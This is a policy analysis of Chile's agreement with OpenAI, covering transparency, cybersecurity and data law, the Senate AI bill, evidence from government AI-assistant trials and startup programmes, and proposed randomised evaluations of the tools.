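A ministry cannot make a document secret by signing a confidentiality clause. Under the constitution and Law 20.285, the transparency law, the state's acts and the documents behind them are public unless a specific legal exception applies. The exceptions include cases where publication would harm a public body's work, national security or people's rights, which can include a company's commercial rights. The clause in the memorandum might help OpenAI show that it regarded something as a trade secret, but the company would still have to show that publication would do harm.

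Anyone can ask for a document, and the ministry normally has 20 working days to answer. If the document could affect OpenAI's rights, the ministry must tell the company, which can object. If the objection gives reasons, the ministry cannot hand the document over. The person who asked can then complain to the Council for Transparency, an autonomous body that decides whether the exception to disclosure applies.

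OpenAI can therefore delay publication even if it is wrong. A delay of some months may be almost as bad as a refusal for a journalist who wants the working committee's minutes, because the committee will have met several more times by then. The contract should be easier to get, since public bodies must publish their purchases without being asked.

### Cybersecurity and official guidance

Law 21.663, the cybersecurity framework law of 2024, treats state administration services as essential. A public body must send a first alert to the national incident team within three hours of learning of an incident that could have significant effects. A leak of patients' records from a supplier's computers could well be such an incident.

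The data protection law will require suppliers to report security breaches to the public body, but it doesn't say within how many hours. A supplier could take a week to tell a hospital about a leak, and the hospital would still have met its own three-hour limit. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the supplier. If the breach involves health data and poses a reasonable risk to patients, the hospital will also have to tell the agency and the patients.

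Chile mostly has guidance on officials' everyday use of AI. This includes the science ministry's Circular 711 and the Council for Transparency's recommendation that public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use. In a more practical guide, the digital government secretariat asks each body to list all the personal data it handles, along with the AI tools and cloud services it uses to handle the data, the foreign companies that receive it and where their servers are. The secretariat also suggests that a committee meet twice a month to deal with the biggest risks first.

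A body that had completed this list could negotiate with OpenAI much more easily, because it would know which of its data a project needed. The guide was written for the original December deadline, and some bodies may put the work off now that the deadline has been postponed.

### The AI bill in the Senate

None of these laws is specifically about AI. An AI bill has been in Congress since 2023 and is now in its second chamber, the Senate. In early November the Senate's science committee unanimously approved it in general, which allows the full Senate to debate it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that the committee had waited for a replacement text that the government had announced but did not submit. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for proposing amendments.

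The bill follows the European Union's AI law and sorts systems into four levels of risk:

| Level | Treatment in the bill |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned, including social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces |
| High | Strict limits and audits, with greater duties for systems in education, employment, health and public order |
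| Limited | Fewer duties than high-risk systems |
| No evident risk | Fewest duties |

A new authority would supervise compliance and could impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, roughly US$1.5 million. A hospital that used an OpenAI model on patients would probably count as an "implementer" and have its own duties. According to La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos* (2026), the bill covers Chilean companies and foreign ones domiciled in Chile. By that description, a hospital that OpenAI served from abroad might bear most of the burden of compliance.

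Lincolao wants a different law. She called the bill "incongruous" (translated from Spanish), and T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she looks instead to the United States and Singapore, which aim to encourage investment and innovation. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and others in the government objected to her draft, partly because it would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their investments from tax at once.

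*Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (El Mostrador, 2026), a column on the agreement, argues for common rules. It says Chile has administrative, data and cybersecurity law, but nothing that requires every public body to assess and audit high-risk systems or to tell people when one has influenced a decision. This is true today. Law 21.719 will fill part of the gap, but only where personal data are involved, and only if its rules on assessments apply to the state. It will not require anyone to check that a hospital's model gives correct summaries.

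The government argues that duties should depend on where a system is used and what it can do there, instead of on a fixed list. This argument has some merit. In September the municipality of Los Ángeles, in southern Chile, presented a tool developed with Google to speed up building permits, which are not among the bill's sensitive areas. A wrong answer about a permit could harm a family far more than a mistake by a school's timetabling software, even though education is on the list. A fixed list also creates paperwork for small, harmless projects.

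A flexible rule works only if someone is able to apply it, and Chilean public services have often lacked the staff to assess the systems they buy. With a list, a hospital director at least knows in advance that she must have the system audited. Experts quoted by Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, see the challenge as cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The minister writing the government's text has also signed agreements with two of the companies it would affect, which adds to the difficulty.

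### An internal memo and a patient's record

Suppose a science ministry official asks ChatGPT to draft a memo on organising a conference, and a hospital doctor asks it to summarise a patient's record.

| Question | Internal memo without personal data | Patients' records |
|---|---|---|
| Does data protection law apply? | No | Yes, with the stricter rules for health data |
| Is a data contract with OpenAI necessary? | No | Yes |
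| Is an impact assessment necessary? | No | Yes under the new law, if that article applies to public bodies |
| How would the body buy the tool? | Perhaps by comparing three quotes | Probably by tender |
| What level of risk under the AI bill? | Probably none evident | Probably high |

The memo could go ahead tomorrow, but the official should still use an account that the ministry controls, because a document without personal data can be sensitive for other reasons. A memo about an upcoming tender might reveal the ministry's budget, and one about a security fault might help an attacker. She also has to check the draft, since her name will be on it.

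The doctor's request needs much more preparation. The hospital would have to show that the summary serves the patient's treatment or the running of the service. It would also have to comply with Law 20.584, on patients' rights, which bars people not involved in a patient's care from seeing the clinical records, apart from listed exceptions. It would need a contract that bans training, limits retention, names OpenAI's subcontractors and covers storage abroad. It would also have to test the summaries against the full records, because a lawful summary can still leave out an allergy and lead to a patient's death.

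The hospital could run the first tests on invented records. It could also try an open model on its own computers, so that no record left the building. That would remove most of the difficulties with suppliers and foreign storage, but the hospital would need the machines and staff to run the model. An open model might also make more mistakes than OpenAI's best one, and the tests on invented records would show how many more.

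## Evidence on AI training, time savings and startup support

A hospital can follow every rule on data and purchasing and still get a tool that saves little time. OpenAI for Chile has no results yet, but other governments have tested similar tools with their staff, and economists have studied whether support programmes, including one in Chile, help startups. The main government trials ended by early 2025. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the mistakes officials encountered are a poor guide to today's tools. Chile can learn more from how the governments measured the benefits and what they left out.

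### What officials reported

In the largest trial, from October to December 2024, 20,000 employees in 12 British government organisations had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

Users estimated their own time savings in a survey near the end of the trial; nobody timed their work. They chose a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17 per cent noticed no clear saving.

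Around 80 per cent of licence holders had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. The survey received 7,115 responses, and only 2 per cent of those who answered had never used the tool. Non-users therefore seem to have been less likely to answer the survey.

Pennsylvania's pilot is closer to what Chile is planning, because it used ChatGPT and OpenAI ran some of the training. The state gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies between March 2024 and March 2025. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants estimated they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes a day.

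That is a fifth of an eight-hour day, which is hard to reconcile with some of the state's other findings. Almost half the participants used ChatGPT only occasionally, for no particular task. At the start, participants expected to use it for six tasks on average, but they later reported half as many. All of them had volunteered, and the state warns that they did not represent its workforce.

Later accounts have repeated the number more than the warning. In a later statement on expanding its use of AI, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania wrote that 175 employees had reported the average saving, although only 136 gave feedback. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still reported the 95-minute figure in August 2026. A similar pilot in North Carolina produced a lower estimate of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day, according to the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative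 AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

Some of Pennsylvania's examples are more persuasive than its average. The state's IT suppliers had to comply with 93 policies totaling more than 500 pages, and staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. Anyone can check this reduction by counting the policies, and it benefits people outside the government. However, when an employee asked ChatGPT for relevant court cases, the cases it gave either did not exist or did not contain the law in question.

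### A more sceptical evaluation

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the British trial and also carried out its own study. It gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Analysts asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 usable diaries.

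Only 18 per cent of the diaries came from staff chosen at random, which limited how much random selection could reduce the bias from using volunteers. Volunteers returned their diaries at roughly twice the rate of randomly chosen staff.

The department's best idea was to count wasted work. If someone did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because she had Copilot, the analysts treated the time she spent on it as a loss. This changed the results a good deal:

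| Task | Average hours saved, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Most of the time saved on drafting remained after the adjustment, presumably because officials have to draft documents anyway. Few of them had to produce images before a tool made it easy. The adjustment deducts a little too much, since some of the extra work was probably worth doing. For example, a record of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up may prevent an argument later.

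The department also watched 11 staff do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results. Copilot users took under 13 minutes on average to summarise reports, compared with more than 41 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They also made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In a spreadsheet exercise, Copilot users were slower and less accurate.

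Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and one weak analyst could have produced the spreadsheet result. Still, respondents had reported a clear time saving for data analysis in their diaries, and people who estimate their own savings cannot subtract the time lost to mistakes they have not noticed. In the diaries, 22 per cent of respondents said they had encountered false or misleading information from Copilot and 43 per cent said they had not, but some of the second group may have missed it.

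The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. It collected little data on the question, so this does not show that Copilot failed. But colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in those who had them.

| Trial | Participants | How they measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff; 7,115 survey responses | One estimate of the usual daily saving | 26 minutes a day |
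| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | 175 volunteers; 136 gave feedback | Estimate in an exit survey | 95 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licence holders; 300 diaries | Estimates task by task, less wasted work | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

These results differ partly because the questions did. The department's figures are for single tasks, so nobody should multiply them by the number of working days. Its usage data help to put the daily estimates in proportion, though. Licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times in 63 working days, or slightly more than once a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, they would have had to save about 23 minutes each time. That is plausible for a report but not for an email. (The people who answered the national survey probably used it more often than that.)

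Neither the national trial nor Pennsylvania's compared its participants with similar staff who lacked the tool. In February 2026 Massachusetts announced it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Giving everyone a tool at once makes its effect very hard to measure later.

### From saved minutes to shorter waits

24 Horas reported that one of the Chilean partnership's three measures is the time people save in their daily lives. None of these trials measured that, and time saved by officials does not necessarily mean faster answers for the public. The Government Digital Service could not find out how officials had spent the time they saved. In the Department for Business and Trade, some officials told interviewers that they had moved on to more strategic work, and others said they had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

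A small saving can still matter a lot to the public if staff use it well. Suppose a benefits office receives and decides 1,000 applications a month and has 2,000 waiting, so each applicant waits about 60 days. Saving 26 minutes in an eight-hour day frees about 5 per cent of the staff's time. If they spend all of it on applications, they can decide 1,050 a month. After six months the backlog will have fallen to 1,700 and the wait to about 49 days.

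If they spend only half of the saved time on applications, the wait falls to about 54 days. It stays at 60 days if they spend the saved time on longer briefings for the minister, or if applications are waiting for a doctor's assessment, which faster paperwork would not speed up. The working committee therefore needs to know what is delaying applications before it chooses a project.

### Does training help?

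Training officials is the most definite part of the Chilean plan, but the trials provide little evidence about training. In the national British trial, professions and departments less familiar with AI reported smaller time savings. That might mean training would help them, or that their work suits the tool less well.

The Department for Business and Trade found that staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it and more likely to recommend it. Less than five hours of formal training made no clear difference, and the result at five hours was weak. Interviewees often found the formal courses too general for their jobs, which supports Chile's plan to fit the training to each official's work.

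But people who like a tool are more likely to spend an evening learning it, so their satisfaction may have led them to take the training. Satisfaction is also the wrong outcome to measure for a course meant to teach officials to check a model's output, because an official who learns how often the model is wrong might reasonably become less satisfied with it.

A better test of training comes from outside government. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned management consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. They deliberately included an exercise of a kind that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI answered it correctly, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the training.

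The training may have made people trust the model more without making them better at spotting its errors. This was a single exercise with GPT-4, which is now very old, and the consultants did much better with it than without it on tasks that suited it. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but that could make the remaining ones harder to catch. The memorandum allows a course for Chilean officials that covers only how to write good instructions, and such a course could have the same effect as the consultants' training.

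Training may also help some officials more than others. Neurodiverse staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more likely than their colleagues to recommend Copilot, and one with dyslexia said it made them more confident writing reports. The statistical evidence is fairly weak because the analysts tested seven groups on two outcomes, so one or two results would probably have looked significant by chance. But the interviews also suggested that the benefits varied. Staff in legal and policy jobs, where exact wording matters, found the tool less useful than those in human resources and communications.

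### An estimate for 1,000 officials

Any estimate for Chile based on the British average depends heavily on its assumptions. If 1,000 officials each worked 225 eight-hour days a year and saved 26 minutes a day, each would save 97.5 of their 1,800 working hours a year, for a total of 97,500 hours.

Some people will not use the tool, so it is reasonable to apply the British usage rate of 80 per cent. Those who do use it will have to check its work. The British respondents may have allowed for the time they spent checking, but not for checks they should have made and did not. The table therefore includes a guess of five more minutes of checking a day for each user.

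| Assumption | Hours saved a year | Equivalent in full-time officials |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 save 26 minutes a day | 97,500 | 54 |
| Only 800 use the tool | 78,000 | 43 |
| The 800 also spend 5 minutes a day on checks | 63,000 | 35 |
| Only 300 use it on a given day, with the same checks | 23,600 | 13 |

The last line uses the Department for Business and Trade's figure for the share of licence holders who used Copilot on an average working day. The resulting estimate may be too low, because some people who reported a daily saving will already have averaged in the days when they did not use the tool. The first line would be about 356,000 hours, or the work of 198 officials, if it used Pennsylvania's 95 minutes.

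Even at the lowest estimate, the time saved could justify a cheap tool. If an account cost US$20 a month, 1,000 of them would cost $240,000 a year, or roughly $4 for each hour saved on the third line and $10 on the last. A public body could lower the cost by taking away unused accounts. It would also have to count training time. A two-day course for everyone would take 16,000 hours, about a quarter of the hours saved in the first year on the third line and two-thirds on the last.

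None of these hours is money in the budget, because the state will still be paying the same 1,000 salaries.

### Startups

Chile has unusually good evidence on startup support because of Start-Up Chile, a government programme that began in 2010. It gave young companies about US$40,000 and a place to work, without taking a share in them. A smaller group also got what the programme called schooling, which included mentoring, regular progress meetings and introductions.

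Such a programme is hard to judge because it picks the most promising applicants, who would probably have done better anyway. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, dealt with this by comparing companies just above and just below the selection threshold. If a programme has 100 places, the companies ranked 100th and 101st are much alike, but only the 100th gets in. Any large later difference between such companies is probably due to the programme.

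They found no evidence that the money and workspace alone improved a company's performance. Companies that also received the schooling raised more money and grew more. The method works best for companies near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who might have made better use of the cash.

This is encouraging for OpenAI for Chile, which offers startups technical advice and mentoring, as Constantin reports, but no investment. However, mentoring in Start-Up Chile always came with money. A founder whose mentor tells her she needs a salesperson can hire one with $40,000, but might not be able to without it.

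A later study in Colombia suggests that advice can help companies even without funding. Gonzalez-Uribe and Reyes (2021), in *Identifying and Boosting "Gazelles"*, studied a programme that gave companies training, tailored advice and publicity but no money. Admission depended partly on luck, because some judges marked more generously than others, and the companies admitted increased their revenue much more than those rejected. In both programmes, though, mentors advised on the business as a whole. An OpenAI engineer can tell a founder how to make an application faster or cheaper to run, but may know nothing about selling to a Chilean hospital and may not be impartial about whether a competitor's model would do the job for less.

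Access to AI is a different kind of help, and there is less evidence on it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in Kenya. They gave a random half of a group of small business owners an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered their questions over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, and those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

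The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems that generic advice could not solve. The result suggests that free access may not help everybody, and that weaker companies may need a human mentor most. The comparison is limited, because most Kenyan small businesses have little in common with a software company in Santiago, and the founders OpenAI helps will mostly be building products with its models instead of asking them for business advice.

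Free credits, like the ones ElevenLabs has promised to Chilean startups, are probably more like Start-Up Chile's money than its schooling. They lower a cost, which helps a company only if that cost was holding it back. That might be true of a startup that runs thousands of hours of audio through a model, but it probably isn't true of one that has no customers yet.

The science ministry could find out at very little expense. If more startups apply than OpenAI can mentor, the ministry could rank them, accept the clearly strong ones, and choose among those in the middle by lottery. If it doesn't hold a lottery, it should at least keep every applicant's score, including those of the startups it rejects, because otherwise it would have only a few success stories as evidence. A researcher could then use the scores to repeat the Start-Up Chile comparison in three years, looking at sales, survival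 and outside investment.

### How Chile could test the tools

A public body could test a tool's effect on the partnership's measures of time, quality and satisfaction together by introducing the tool to its offices in random order. The offices still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and no manager would have to accept being left out, because every office would eventually get the tool.

The science ministry does not have enough similar offices for this, so it would need a partner, such as a benefits service with many local branches. Suppose the partner has 24 offices. In February it draws lots to choose 12 offices that get the tool and the training in March, while the other 12 wait until September. Without the draw, the keenest managers would go first, and their offices might have improved anyway.

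The service would measure time by counting the days from each application to the decision in its ordinary records, and would ignore officials' own estimates of the time saved. It should include every application in the first 12 offices, even those handled by officials who never open the tool, because it has to decide whether to pay for the tool for all officials. Leaving those applications out would show only the tool's effect among officials who choose to use it.

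Measuring the quality of decisions takes more effort. The service could take 200 decisions at random from each group, remove anything that identifies the office, and have experienced officials check them against the rules. With samples this size, it would probably notice if errors doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but it could easily miss a rise to 13 per cent. It would need much larger samples if a single mistake could stop someone's pension.

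To measure satisfaction, the service would send the same short survey to a random selection of applicants in both groups. The selection should include people whose applications failed or are still pending. If only people who had received a decision were surveyed, an office could look better because its unhappiest applicants were still waiting.

The main difficulty is the number of offices. As a rule of thumb, the smallest effect that such a test will detect four times out of five is 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of offices in each group and *s* is how much the change in waiting times normally varies between offices, measured as a standard deviation. If *s* is 8 days and *n* is 12, the smallest detectable effect is about 9 days.

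In the benefits office example, the wait fell by 11 days when staff spent all the time they saved on applications, and by 6 days when they spent half of it. A trial with 24 offices would probably detect the 11-day fall but miss the 6-day fall, which would take nearly 60 offices to detect. A small trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real benefit, so the service should report the range of effects consistent with its results.

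Officials in offices still waiting for the official tool might use ChatGPT on their own accounts, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The service could ask them about this anonymously, and their answers would be useful in any case.

The training needs a separate test, because if offices get the tool and the course together, the ministry can't tell which one helped. This test is easier to run because the ministry can randomly choose which individual officials take the course first. If 1,000 sign up, half could take it in the first month and half in the fourth. Between the two courses, everyone would review the same ten AI-written drafts, some with planted errors. The ministry would count how many errors each group caught and how many correct passages each group wrongly changed. It could run the test during the free stage, using invented documents.

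The science ministry could also test the tool without involving other offices, using the many questions it answers from researchers who apply for funds. Officials could answer a randomly chosen half of the questions with AI and the rest without it, and the ministry could compare how long researchers waited and how many answers were wrong. The same officials would answer both sets, so some habits would carry over, but hundreds of questions would give a far more precise result than two dozen offices.

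Neither OpenAI nor the officials who chose the project should run these tests or score the results. A Chilean university could do both, much as ChileCompra planned to work with academics on its procurement experiment. Before the draw, the working committee should publish the result that would lead it to stop the project, such as a doubling of errors, because after six months of courses and meetings most of the people involved will have some reason to continue.
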